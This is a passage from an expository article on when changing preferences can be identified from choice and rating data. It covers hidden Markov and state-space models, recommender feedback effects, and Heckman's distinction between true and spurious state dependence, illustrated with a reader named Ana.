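$$\binom{b+n-1}{n-1} \ge K.$$

The left-hand side counts the different tallies that $b$ picks among $n$ options can produce. Two picks between politics and sport can produce three tallies (two politics, one of each, two sport), enough for three states. The number of consecutive mornings the theorem requires falls quickly as options are added.

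| Number of states | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | 7 | 5 |

For three states and two options, five mornings is the minimum. The model has nine unknowns (six transition probabilities and three choice probabilities), and four mornings of stationary data give only eight independent numbers.

Even when the data supply more independent numbers than the model has unknowns, the parameters may not be recoverable. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman in which people belong to one of three fixed hidden classes and answer four yes-or-no questions. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent numbers, but the set of distributions the model can produce has only 13 dimensions. Infinitely many sets of parameters therefore give the same distribution of answers.

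The first general result of this kind dates from 1969, when, as Allman and colleagues recount, Ted Petrie proved that hidden Markov models are generically identified from the full probability distribution of the observed process. His conditions are that no choice probability is zero, the transition matrix is invertible, and in some state every option has a different probability. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since they exclude the reader with $a = 1$, whose parameters can be recovered from three mornings.

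The parameters for which the generic theorems fail have measure zero, but Allman and colleagues don't list them, so an analyst can't check whether a particular model is among them. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, give checkable conditions. The choice distributions only have to differ from each other, so there can be more states than options. The transition matrix must still have full rank, and the chain must be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. With $K$ states, $2K+1$ consecutive observations from a stationary chain are then enough (seven for three states).

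Both conditions on the states matter. Suppose Ana has one sport state and two politics states, keen and mild. The two politics states give the same probabilities for the next day's state, and whenever she enters politics she is equally likely to be in either. If she opens politics with probability 0.9 when keen and 0.7 when mild, her picks have the same distribution as they would with probabilities 0.85 and 0.75, or with a single politics state at 0.8. The two states have different choice probabilities, but the transition matrix is not full rank because their rows are identical.

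Recovery can also fail when two states have the same choice probabilities. Suppose Ana reads politics either because it interests her or because her job requires it, and opens it equally often in both cases. If she is also equally likely to switch to preferring sport from either state, the model is equivalent to one with two states, and no record of her choices can show how often she moves from duty to interest, which may be the change that matters most to someone studying preferences.

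Stationarity is a strong assumption for a new app, whose first readers may arrive mostly curious about politics before their interests settle into a long-run pattern. Alexandrovich and colleagues also cover an unknown starting distribution, but their theorem then uses 36 observations for three states instead of seven. For two options, Schönhuth (2011) shows in *Generic Identification of Binary-Valued Hidden Markov Processes* that $2K-1$ observations are generically enough without stationarity, or five for three states.

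### When the number of states is unknown

The results of Gassiat and colleagues and of Allman and colleagues take the number of states as given, but an analyst of preferences seldom knows it. Alexandrovich and colleagues prove that the full probability distribution of the observed process also determines the number of states, provided that the true model and the alternatives all meet certain conditions. The example with keen and mild politics states shows why these conditions are needed, since a two-state model and a three-state model produced the same picks.

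The number of states must be limited when the run of mornings is finite. Schönhuth notes that a hidden Markov model with enough states can reproduce any probability distribution over sequences of a given length. For two options and $n$ mornings, $2^n$ states are enough, which is about a billion for a month of Ana's picks. Each state in this construction stands for a whole sequence of picks, so it need not reflect her taste. Such a model could reproduce the effects of habit as well as those of a changing preference.

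Schönhuth's own method needs at least $2K-1$ observations for $K$ states, so 30 mornings allow up to 15 states. Even a perfect fit within that limit doesn't prove the model is right, because some process that isn't a hidden Markov model will match it for 30 mornings and differ from it afterwards.

### When the law of change itself varies

Ana may be more likely to turn to sport on a Friday night than on a Monday night. *Consistency of the maximum likelihood estimator in seasonal hidden Markov models* (Touron, 2018) lets both the transition law and the choice probabilities vary over a repeating period, such as a week. The paper applies its model to rainfall, but the same mathematics works for choices. The observations identify every day's transition matrix and choice distributions if each matrix is invertible, each day's choice distributions are linearly independent, and the chain meets some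 further conditions on how it moves. The proof generalises the subtraction above and applies it to three neighbouring days at a time.

The names of the states cause more trouble here because the analyst can swap them separately on each day. For example, one analyst might say that Ana keeps her state with probability 0.75 each night and that the first state always favours politics. If another analyst swaps the names every second day, Ana changes state with probability 0.75 each night, and the first state favours politics one day and sport the next. Both accounts give every sequence of clicks the same probability, so neither analyst can tell from the clicks whether Ana usually keeps her state or usually changes it.

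Most people would choose the first account because it keeps the meaning of each state fixed, which assumes that the choice model is stable. A weaker assumption can also be enough. If match reports make everyone more likely to pick sport on Saturdays, the probabilities of opening politics might fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.05. The analyst can still link the states across days by assuming that the state with more politics picks on Friday also has more on Saturday.

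Similar reasoning applies when the transition law depends on what the app shows. Suppose the two articles stay the same, but the app adds a photograph of either a football match or parliament. The photograph affects Ana's taste the next day but not today's pick. If the app chooses photographs at random, the analyst can group readers by the sequence of photographs they saw and apply the three-view argument to each group. A stable choice model lets the analyst match the states across groups and recover one transition law for each photograph.

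If the app instead picks photographs according to earlier clicks, Monday's click affects Tuesday's photograph, which affects Wednesday's taste. Monday's and Wednesday's picks are then no longer independent given Tuesday's state. The analyst can restore this independence, which the argument needs, by giving more weight to readers who saw a photograph that was unlikely after their earlier clicks. This works only if every photograph had some chance of appearing after every history. Otherwise the log has the same gap as the log from the old app, which showed only sport-heavy menus.

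### States that rule options out

Sometimes an analyst knows in advance that people in a certain state never choose certain options. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies how much can be recovered from this kind of knowledge. The types can be different people, or different states of one person at different times. The observed shares of each option satisfy $p = M\pi$, where $\pi$ lists the shares of the types and each column of $M$ gives one type's choice probabilities. The analyst knows only which entries of $M$ are zero.

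Suppose the app adds a cooking article and readers are in one of three states. Some will open only politics, some will open politics or sport, and some might open anything. Each state can be paired with a different article that its readers might open: politics with the first state, sport with the second and cooking with the third. Kops and colleagues prove that the shares of the states are generically identified exactly when such a pairing exists. Only one pairing is possible here, so the shares are identified for all values of the positive probabilities. With only two articles, the three states could not each be paired with a different one, and data from one morning would not be enough to identify the shares.

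The pairing ensures that the equations have a single solution for $\pi$ once the entries of $M$ are fixed, but finding that solution requires knowing those entries. If 10 per cent of readers open cooking, the share of readers in the third state is 30 per cent when people in that state pick cooking a third of the time, but only 20 per cent when they pick it half the time.

Kops and colleagues also recover the entries of $M$, using choices on three occasions and Kruskal's theorem. Here they assume each person keeps the same type on all three occasions, so the result identifies a population's mix of types and how each type chooses, but not how a person's type changes. A hidden Markov model can use the same three-way table by treating Tuesday's state as the type. But the known zeros then apply directly only to Tuesday's picks, since a reader who would open only politics on Tuesday may have been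 willing to open anything on Monday.

Known zeros can also help the analyst name the states. If people in one state never choose meat and people in the others sometimes do, the analyst can call the first the vegetarian state without relying on which dishes people choose most often. The name still depends on the choice model's assumption that vegetarians never order meat, even by mistake.

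## What can be recovered when preferences drift continuously?

A listener who tires of a band usually does so gradually. State-space models describe this kind of change. They represent a person's preference as a hidden vector, with one rule for how the vector changes and another that links it to the person's response. In a recommender system, both rules can include the item shown, because Ana's response depends on which article she gets and the article may also change her taste. Most of the theorems assume that she responds with a rating, so suppose for now that the app shows her one article each morning and she gives it a score, which can be negative.

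Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, study the linear version. Let $s_t$ list the features of the article on day $t$, so that the menu is a single item, and let $y_t$ be Ana's rating. The model is

$$u_{t+1} = A u_t + B s_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = s_t^\top C u_t + z_t.$$

The matrix $A$ determines how much of today's state carries over to tomorrow, $B$ determines how the article moves it, and $w_t$ is random drift unrelated to the article. $C$ converts the hidden state into weights on features, so $Cu_t$ gives how much Ana values politics, sport and other features on day $t$. The last term, $z_t$, is noise in the rating. The analyst sees only the articles and the ratings.

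### From ratings to the effects of past articles

In the simplest case, $s_t = 1$ for a sport article and $s_t = -1$ for a politics article. Ana's leaning towards sport is a single number, $\ell_t = Cu_t$. Apart from noise, she rates a sport article at $\ell_t$ and a politics article at $-\ell_t$. Suppose her leaning is the sum of a lasting interest, which keeps 90 per cent of its value overnight, and a passing curiosity, which keeps 50 per cent. A sport article adds 0.1 to the interest and 0.4 to the curiosity, and a politics article subtracts the same amounts.

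One sport article therefore raises her leaning by 0.5 the next day. The effect falls to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.29$ the day after that, then to 0.181 and 0.123 on the following two days. We call these effects $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and $g_4$. In the general model, the effect after $k$ days is $g_k = CA^{k-1}B$.

The analyst can estimate these effects without ever seeing the hidden state:

1. Substitute the rule of motion into itself repeatedly. Ana's leaning becomes a sum of the effects of past articles, $\ell_t = g_1 s_{t-1} + g_2 s_{t-2} + \dots$, plus accumulated drift.
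2. Multiply by today's article to get the rating, $y_t = g_1 s_t s_{t-1} + g_2 s_t s_{t-2} + \dots$, plus noise. The hidden state no longer appears, and the analyst can compute every product on the right from the log.
3. Cut the sum off after $L$ days, when the remaining effects are small, and regress the ratings on the products. The coefficients are estimates of $g_1, \dots, g_L$.

If the app picks each article by tossing a coin, the effects of articles before yesterday's cancel out on average. The first coefficient then gives Ana's average rating, which is 0.5 on days when the article is of the same kind as yesterday's and −0.5 on days when it is of the other kind.

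With $p$ features, each $g_k$ is a $p \times p$ matrix. One entry might give the effect of reading about sport on the weight Ana puts on politics $k$ days later. The analyst can learn that entry only from days when a politics article followed a sport article by $k$ days. The matrices contain $p^2L$ unknowns. With ten features and a two-week memory, that is 1,400, and a reader who rates one article a day would take nearly four years to supply that many ratings. In a simulation by Sattar and colleagues with three features and a memory of 50 days, the error peaked at 500 days, when there were 450 usable ratings for 450 unknowns, and then fell steadily.

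They prove that, for suitably random articles, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the analyst has one sequence of $T$ ratings. The proof requires the system to be stable, meaning that the effect of any article eventually fades. This assumption fails if an article permanently changes a reader's taste, or if the taste drifts as a random walk.

### Two accounts of the same reader

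The effects also contain information about the hidden state. From the third onwards, each of Ana's effects equals 1.4 times the one before it minus 0.45 times the one before that. Four effects are enough to find these two multipliers. The overnight survival rates are then the two numbers that add up to 1.4 and multiply to 0.45, which are 0.9 and 0.5. Sattar and colleagues use a general version of this calculation, the Ho–Kalman algorithm, which arranges the effects in a large matrix and factors it to obtain $A$, $B$ and $C$.

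The factors are not unique, however. Take any invertible matrix $R$ and describe the hidden state by $\tilde u_t = Ru_t$ instead. Let $\tilde A = RAR^{-1}$, $\tilde B = RB$, $\tilde C = CR^{-1}$ and $\tilde w_t = Rw_t$. Then

$$\tilde u_{t+1} = R(Au_t + Bs_t + w_t) = \tilde A\tilde u_t + \tilde B s_t + \tilde w_t, \qquad \tilde C\tilde u_t = CR^{-1}Ru_t = Cu_t.$$

The new model has the same form and gives the same ratings for every sequence of articles. The effects of articles on the feature weights are also the same, because every $R$ cancels:

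$$\tilde C\tilde A^{k-1}\tilde B = CR^{-1}\,RA^{k-1}R^{-1}\,RB = CA^{k-1}B.$$

For Ana, one such change of coordinates uses her leaning $\ell_t$ and a background level $m_t$ as the hidden state. Leaving out the random drift, they move by

$$\ell_{t+1} = 0.5\,\ell_t + 0.4\,m_t + 0.5\,s_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + 0.1\,s_t.$$

A sport article again raises her leaning by 0.5, then 0.29, then 0.181. But this account gives Ana a single taste for sport, which a slowly moving background pulls along, while the original account gave her two separate interests that add up. Only the original account specifies how much of her present taste is lasting. An analyst could choose between the accounts by assuming that the hidden parts never influence each other, but couldn't test that assumption with Ana's ratings.

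Both accounts give the same average response of Ana's feature weights to any sequence of articles, and knowing that response is enough to steer her. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sequence of items with the highest expected total rating depends only on the effects $CA^{k-1}B$. If the app shows Ana sport every day, her leaning approaches 1.8 on average, and if it shows her politics every day, her leaning approaches −1.8. Her average rating approaches 1.8 in both cases. A system that maximises ratings would therefore push her to one side, though its objective favours neither.

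The regression also misses changes in Ana's taste that articles don't cause, because it estimates only how she responds to recommendations. If her interest in politics rises and falls with events in her own life, the method treats those changes as noise.

### When the articles vary too little

Suppose the app alternates between sport and politics, so $s_t s_{t-1}$ is always −1 and $s_t s_{t-2}$ is always 1. Ana's average rating settles at $-0.5 + 0.29 - 0.181 + \dots \approx -0.32$. A reader with no lasting interest, whose curiosity halves overnight and moves by 0.48 with each article, would settle at the same average, even though the two readers would respond quite differently to a month of sport.

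So the sequence must include both kinds of article and vary their order. Sattar and colleagues prove that a long enough sequence of independent random articles varies enough if the articles' features average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. With high probability, every possible combination of the unknown effects then influences the ratings, and the evidence about each combination grows in proportion to the number of days. Engineers call this condition persistence of excitation.

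Real apps choose articles based on earlier ratings, which can bias the regression. Suppose articles have no effect on Ana, but her leaning drifts slowly by itself. When it drifts towards sport, she rates sport highly and the app shows her more of it. The log then contains many sport articles followed by high ratings for sport, and the regression attributes her taste for sport to the articles, even though the taste came first.

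*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system can adapt to ratings and still estimate the effects. The system fixes its items for a block of days, then updates its estimates before choosing the next block. Its regression omits ratings from the first days of each block, so the recent items that influenced each remaining rating were all chosen before the block began. Drift from before the block can still affect both the choice of items and the ratings, but because the dynamics are stable, its influence fades during those first days, and the proof bounds what remains. An earlier method by Choi and colleagues used a separate phase of random items before committing to a plan. Its total shortfall from the best plan grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, compared with roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for the block method.

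Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that assumes preferences are fixed, even though its suggestions shift users' tastes towards the suggested items. Under certain conditions, it still learns the population's preferences. But the less it explores, the more it can polarise its users.

### Recovering where a reader started

A different problem arises when the analyst already knows the law of change and wants to find the preference a person had at the beginning. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study it with a model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Both the preference $u_t$ and the item $s_t$ are vectors of length 1, and the rating is $y_t = u_t^\top s_t$. After each item, the preference becomes

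$$u_{t+1} = \frac{u_t + \eta_t\, y_t\, s_t}{\lVert u_t + \eta_t\, y_t\, s_t\rVert},$$

where the step size $\eta_t$ sets how strongly recommendations affect the person. The division keeps the length at 1, so a greater weight on one feature leaves less for the others.

Let $(1,0)$ be a politics article and $(0,1)$ a sport article. One reader, Ana, starts at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and likes both. Another reader, Ben, starts at $(0.6, -0.8)$, so he likes politics as much as Ana does but dislikes sport. If the app shows them only politics, with a step size of 0.5, their ratings change as follows.

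| Politics articles read so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the next politics article, both readers | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Rating Ana would give a sport article | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Rating Ben would give a sport article | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.02 |

The log contains only the first row of ratings, which is always identical for Ana and Ben. A single sport article would distinguish them. But if ratings contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sport article on the first morning is enough to tell them apart, while one after ten politics articles gives the analyst very little information, because by then the recommendations have made the two readers almost the same.

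Dean and Morgenstern's general result is that the ratings determine the initial preference locally if the items shown span the feature space. Items span the space when no direction is at right angles to all of them, as the sport direction was when the app showed only politics. "Locally" means that no other initial preference close to the true one gives the same ratings, but the proposition does not rule out a distant one that does.

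Exact ratings rule out distant starting points too. The analyst can use the rating to compute the length in the denominator, $\sqrt{1 + (2\eta_t + \eta_t^2)\,y_t^2}$. After one politics article, Ana rates sport at 0.664. The denominator was 1.204, and the politics article added nothing to her weight on sport, so that weight must have started at $1.204 \times 0.664 = 0.8$. The analyst can undo each later update in the same way to find the initial preference's product with every item shown. If the items span the space, only one starting point has those products.

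This calculation depends on knowing the form of the update rule and on ratings without noise. The step size $\eta$ can be unknown if it is constant, because $1/y_t^2 - 1$ falls by a factor of $(1+\eta)^2$ each time, so two ratings of the same article determine $\eta$. For Ana and Ben it falls from 1.78 to 0.79, a factor of 2.25, so $\eta = 0.5$. A third rating can then test the rule. The method fails if the reader starts exactly neutral towards the article or perfectly aligned with it, since the rating then never changes.

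Spanning is a weaker requirement than the variation Sattar and colleagues need. One politics article and one sport article are enough to find the starting point when the law is known, but finding an unknown law requires seeing how the ratings change across many combinations of past and present articles.

An app that maximises ratings has little reason to collect even the evidence that would separate Ana from Ben. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if it keeps showing a reader any one article the reader initially likes, the total rating it loses stays below a fixed bound, however long it runs. It can therefore show politics to both readers. A designer who wants to leave their tastes unchanged does need to know their initial tastes. Dean and Morgenstern also show how to choose a random mix of articles that keeps a known preference approximately in place, if the available articles are varied enough.

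### What a choice leaves out

If Ana only says whether she likes or dislikes each article, instead of rating it, spanning is no longer enough to recover her starting point. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, each politics or sport article changes the relative size of her two weights but never the sign of either. Readers who start at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ will therefore both like every article of either kind, in any order. Asking which of the two articles they prefer would separate these readers, but each answer only narrows the range of possible starting points, whereas an exact rating gives a number. Ratings also fix the zero point and scale of a person's utilities, which choices do not determine.

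If choices are noisy, as in the logit rule, their frequencies carry information about the strength of a preference, but hidden drift makes that strength harder to infer. Suppose that on mornings after a certain sequence of articles, Ana's utility for sport exceeds her utility for politics by 1 on average. If the gap is always exactly 1, she picks sport with probability 0.73. If random drift makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 0.65, the same as for a constant gap of about 0.6. Averaging choices in the way the regression averages ratings would therefore understate the effects of articles by an amount that depends on the unknown drift. Correlations between her choices on nearby days could help to separate the drift from the articles' effects, as they did in the hidden Markov model.

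Research on learning from choices and on hidden dynamics has advanced recently, but largely separately. The results of Choi and colleagues and of Hwang and colleagues assume numerical rewards. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) estimates weights from logit choices among any number of options, but it treats those weights as fixed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) covers comparisons between two options and draws on a 2025 result by Chidambaram and colleagues that identifying hidden differences between people can require feedback richer than a binary choice. None of these results establishes when choices alone identify a hidden linear system like Ana's.

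### Tastes as smooth curves

Marketing researchers fit drifting preferences to choices, usually by letting the coefficients of a logit model vary over time. *A Gaussian Process Model of Cross-Category Dynamics in Brand Choice* (Dew and Fan, 2021) applies such a model to grocery purchases. A shopper's utility for a brand is a weighted sum of its price, its promotions and an indicator for the brand itself, plus the usual logit error. The weights vary continuously over time.

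By Dew and Fan's account, many earlier models assumed that each person's weight was a common trend plus a fixed personal difference, $\beta_i(t) = \mu(t) + \theta_i$. Everyone's tastes then move in parallel, so such a model would miss opposite changes that cancel out on average. Dew and Fan instead write each weight $k$ of shopper $i$ as

$$\beta_{ik}(t) = \alpha_k + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \omega_{ikl}\, f_l(t),$$

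where $\alpha_k$ is a population average, the $L$ curves $f_l$ are common to all shoppers, and the loadings $\omega_{ikl}$ say how strongly each shopper's weight follows each curve. Two shoppers can follow the same curve in opposite directions. Because one curve can affect several product categories, frequent purchases of one product also help to estimate a shopper's tastes in a category where she rarely buys.

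A shopper makes too few purchases in any one week to estimate that week's weights from them alone, so the model needs an assumption about how the weights change. It gives each curve a Gaussian process prior, which treats the curve as random but smooth. The correlation between the curve's values at times $t$ and $t'$ is $\exp(-(t-t')^2/2\rho^2)$. With $\rho$ equal to ten weeks, the correlation is 0.61 between values ten weeks apart and 0.01 between values thirty weeks apart, so purchases inform the estimates for nearby weeks but have almost no effect on those for distant weeks. The prior replaces a transition law. It also tends to turn an abrupt change of taste into a gradual one if there are few purchases around the change.

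Choices do not determine the zero point or scale of utilities, so Dew and Fan set the value of the best-selling brand in each category to zero for everyone at all times and keep the scale of the logit disturbance constant. They also fix the amplitude of the curves, since doubling a curve and halving its loadings would leave every $\beta_{ik}(t)$ the same. Even with these normalisations, reversing the signs of a curve and its loadings does not change any $\beta_{ik}(t)$, so the curves are arbitrary in the same way as Ana's hidden coordinates.

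These curves depend on the date, and the model has no term for the effect of past purchases or promotions on a shopper's weights. It can describe how price sensitivity moved around the 2008 recession, but it can't predict how a shopper's tastes would have developed if the shop had run different promotions. The effects $CA^{k-1}B$ make that kind of prediction possible for recommendations.

### Nonlinear change

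Linear models cannot represent saturation or thresholds, such as an interest that grows quickly only after several articles. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) states a theorem for a much more flexible model, in which a user's next preference can be any suitably smooth random function of her current one and her social network's behaviour. Her response to an item depends on her preference at the time, the item, its current popularity and some fixed background characteristics.

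The theorem's conclusion is stronger than the linear one in one respect, because the analyst can recover each of the preference's $n$ components without mixing it with the others, up to an invertible transformation of its own scale. In Ana's case, that would show which hidden parts are separate. To get this result, Li and colleagues assume that the components vary independently given the previous state and the social network, which is much the same as assuming that separate parts exist.

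They also require at least $2n+1$ sufficiently different states of the social network, or five for a preference with two components. This number comes from comparing the true model with another model that fits the data equally well. Each state of the network gives an equation involving the derivatives of the function that links the two models' hidden components. Subtracting one equation from the others leaves $2n$ equations in $2n$ unknown terms. If these equations are independent, all the terms must be zero, so each component in the other model depends on only one true component.

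"Sufficiently different" is a demanding condition. If each component of tomorrow's preference follows a normal distribution and the network shifts its average but not its spread, half of the quantities that must vary stay constant. The condition then fails however many networks the analyst observes. To meet it, the behaviour of a user's friends would have to change how predictable her tastes are, as well as their direction.

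The theorem doesn't yet apply to clicks. Its proof requires an injective response function, meaning that different preferences always produce different responses, so the analyst can infer the preference from the response. But Li and colleagues define the response as 0 or 1, and two values can't distinguish a continuous range of preferences. A single numerical rating wouldn't be enough either if the preference has two or more components, because no continuous function can combine two continuous numbers into one without losing information. Sattar and colleagues avoid this problem by combining ratings from many days, while Li and colleagues treat the previous day's preference as observed, on the grounds that the analyst can work it out step by step from a known starting point.

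Their software also departs from the theorem by treating the next preference as an exact function of the inputs. The theorem requires the next preference to be random, with a smooth, positive density. Li and colleagues tested the system on data from the review sites Ciao, Epinions and Yelp. It beat most of the alternatives at recommending items that simulated users would accept, but a system can do this without recovering the components of anyone's preference.

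## Has the preference changed, or is it habit or a fixed difference between people?

In the hidden Markov and state-space models, Ana makes repeated picks because her preference lasts for a while. But readers may also make repeated picks because their tastes differ and never change, or because opening one kind of article makes them more likely to open that kind again. Economists call this direct effect of past choices on later ones state dependence, and habit is a familiar example.

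Suppose the app again offers one politics article and one sport article every morning, and readers repeat the previous day's pick 66 per cent of the time. Every explanation in the table produces this repeat rate. The columns give the covariance of picks across a large panel of readers, with politics coded as +1 and sport as −1.

| Why readers repeat themselves | 1 day apart | 2 days apart | 3 days apart |
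|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes: half open politics with probability 0.783 every day, half with probability 0.217 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Hidden preference with slips: readers follow their state with probability 0.9 and keep it overnight with probability 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Hidden preference without slips: readers always follow their state and keep it with probability 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.102 | 0.033 |
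| Habit: readers repeat yesterday's pick with probability 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.102 | 0.033 |

Choices from three mornings are enough to distinguish fixed tastes from the other explanations. If tastes never change, Monday's pick predicts a pick next year as well as it predicts Tuesday's, so the covariance between picks doesn't fall as the time between them grows. If readers differ permanently and their tastes also drift, the covariance falls for a while and then levels off above zero.

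The last two rows agree at every lag. If Ana never picks against her taste, her sequence of picks is the same as her sequence of tastes. Keeping a taste with probability 0.66 then gives every sequence of picks the same probability as repeating a pick with probability 0.66 does, so no statistic can distinguish the two, however long the record.

Habit can reproduce the choices predicted by the account with slips. A one-day habit can't produce covariances that halve each day, but a habit with a longer memory can. In the model with slips, a reader who opened politics on both of the first two mornings opens it on the third with probability 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a reader who opened sport and then politics. A reader with no hidden preference could follow these probabilities, and the corresponding ones for every longer history, out of habit, and her record would look the same. Habit can match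 any hidden-preference model in this way. The covariances therefore count against habit only if the analyst limits how much of the past a habit can depend on.

### True and spurious state dependence

The standard terms, true and spurious state dependence, come from Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). State dependence is true if a person who had a past experience behaves differently now from how an otherwise identical person without it would. It is spurious if past experience predicts present behavior only because both reflect a lasting characteristic of the person that the analyst hasn't measured.

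The difference matters for policy. If a spell of unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, a temporary programme that keeps people in work will still reduce unemployment years later. If some people are just more prone to unemployment, the benefit ends with the programme. Likewise, a month of sport-heavy menus has a lasting effect on Ana only if what she reads changes what she later picks.

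A changed preference can produce either true or spurious state dependence. Heckman counts a preference altered by past choices as true state dependence, so the dependence is true if reading about sport makes Ana fonder of sport. If her taste drifts for unrelated reasons, the dependence is spurious, as it would be if readers had fixed differences in taste.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with people who draw balls from urns, where a red ball means that the event happens. With fixed differences, people have urns with different mixtures of red and black balls, and they put back each ball they draw. With true state dependence, everyone starts with identical urns, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn. With a drifting hidden preference, the urns also start alike, but a random part of the contents is replaced after each draw, whatever the colour drawn. Past draws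 then still help to predict later ones, but less and less as time passes.

Heckman credits Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman with showing in 1951 that separating true from spurious state dependence requires the histories of individuals. But individual histories are sometimes not enough. Suppose every reader starts with one politics ball and one sport ball. Each morning the reader draws a ball, opens that section, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. The probability of politics, politics, sport is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$. Suppose instead that nobody has a habit and each reader has a fixed probability $p$ of opening politics, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. The probability of the same sequence is the average of $p^2(1-p)$, which is $\frac13 - \frac14 = \frac1{12}$. Every other sequence, of any length, also has the same probability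 in both populations. The covariance is one third at every lag in both, so a covariance that never falls doesn't prove that tastes are fixed.

Habit and fixed differences between people predict the same choices only if politics and sport reinforce themselves equally. In Heckman's version of the urn, each red draw adds a red ball, but black draws add nothing. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the probability of drawing red then black is 1/6, while the probability of black then red is 1/4. Fixed differences would make the two orders equally likely, so a panel that records the order of each person's choices can rule them out.

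### Assigning the article

A randomised trial can separate habit from a hidden preference where records can't. Suppose that on Monday the app shows each reader just one article, either politics or sport, chosen by coin toss, and every reader opens hers. On Tuesday the app shows everyone both.

Under the one-day habit, 66 per cent of readers given politics on Monday open politics on Tuesday, compared with 34 per cent of those given sport. If the repetition comes from a fixed taste or a drifting hidden preference that reading doesn't affect, the figure is 50 per cent in both groups, because the coin toss made them alike. The trial also distinguishes the two urn populations, since only readers with growing urns would respond to Monday's article.

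The app could instead leave the choice to the reader and randomise which article appears at the top. If putting a politics article there on Monday makes her 20 percentage points more likely to open politics that day, the one-day habit makes her 6.4 points more likely to open it on Tuesday ($0.32 \times 20$). This version assumes that Monday's layout affects Tuesday's pick only through what the reader opened on Monday (an exclusion restriction). A striking headline could violate this assumption by catching the interest of people who never opened the article.

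A positive result shows that reading affects later picks, but not how. Ana may have come to care more about sport, or she may tap the sport section out of routine. Checking whether the effect extends to sport podcasts or a different app could help distinguish these, because a new interest would probably carry over and a routine probably wouldn't.

### Evidence from work and shopping

Without a trial, economists look for changes in circumstances that could substitute for random assignment. Heckman studied white married women in the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics. Among those aged 45 to 59 in 1968, 95 per cent of the women who worked that year also worked in 1969, compared with 14 per cent of the women who didn't work in 1968.

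His model explains whether a woman works by her measured circumstances, her past work and an unmeasured propensity to work that can be correlated from year to year. Changes in circumstances help separate the effect of past work from that of the propensity. For example, two groups of women might have the same number of young children this year but have had different numbers last year. If the number of children is unrelated to the propensity, the groups should be equally likely to work now unless past work has a direct effect. If past work makes a woman more likely to work now, the group that had more children last year should be less likely to work now, because fewer of them were working then.

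Heckman found some evidence that past work directly raised the chance of working among the older women, but the effect looked weak for women aged 30 to 44. Estimates that controlled poorly for unmeasured differences between women greatly overstated the effect. He also found that a woman's unmeasured propensity to work was not fixed. Its estimated correlation was about 0.92 between successive years and 0.85 between years two apart. A fixed component plus independent yearly shocks would make these correlations equal. Under a first-order Markov process, the two-year correlation would be the product of the two one-year correlations, $0.915 \times 0.918 \approx 0.84$, which is close to the estimate. These estimates come from three years of data and assume normally distributed disturbances, so the evidence for slow drift depends partly on that assumption.

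The weight given to each explanation has shifted since then. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that Hyslop (1999) found fixed differences much less important once he let unmeasured factors be correlated from year to year, and could no longer reject the assumption that having children is unrelated to those factors. It also finds that a fairly small amount of misreported employment is enough to overturn Hyslop's findings. A few wrong entries make a steady worker look as though she stopped and restarted, and a model that doesn't allow for reporting errors has to treat those changes as real.

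In shopping data, prices can substitute for the coin toss. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) studied household purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. Households tended to buy the brand they had bought last time, and this held when the model allowed a very flexible distribution of fixed tastes. As a check, the researchers shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips. Shuffling doesn't change how often a household buys each brand, so an effect that came from fixed tastes should survive it, but the estimated effect of the last purchase largely disappeared.

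A drifting taste would pass that check too, because shuffling also destroys its persistence. Dubé and colleagues therefore looked at past prices. A low price for one brand last month changed what people bought then, but it shouldn't change what they buy today unless purchases directly affect later ones. Past prices helped predict today's choices, which points to true state dependence. This evidence isn't conclusive, since past prices can also affect what people expect to pay in future.

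The paper then compares three economic explanations: loyalty, the cost of searching among brands, and learning about their quality. It concludes that the data fit only loyalty. Loyalty here means that past purchases or consumption have changed the preference, so this is evidence of preference change as well as state dependence.

*Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* studies car rentals in which customers book one class of car and receive a free upgrade. Because they drive a different class from the one they chose, the analyst can test whether later bookings follow the experience or the original taste. The paper finds some true state dependence, but less than an analysis that ignores the upgrades would suggest.

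### Choices made before the record begins

Habit and fixed differences are also easy to confuse because most records start in the middle of a person's history. Ana had read the news for years before the data began, so her first recorded click reflects both her taste and her earlier reading.

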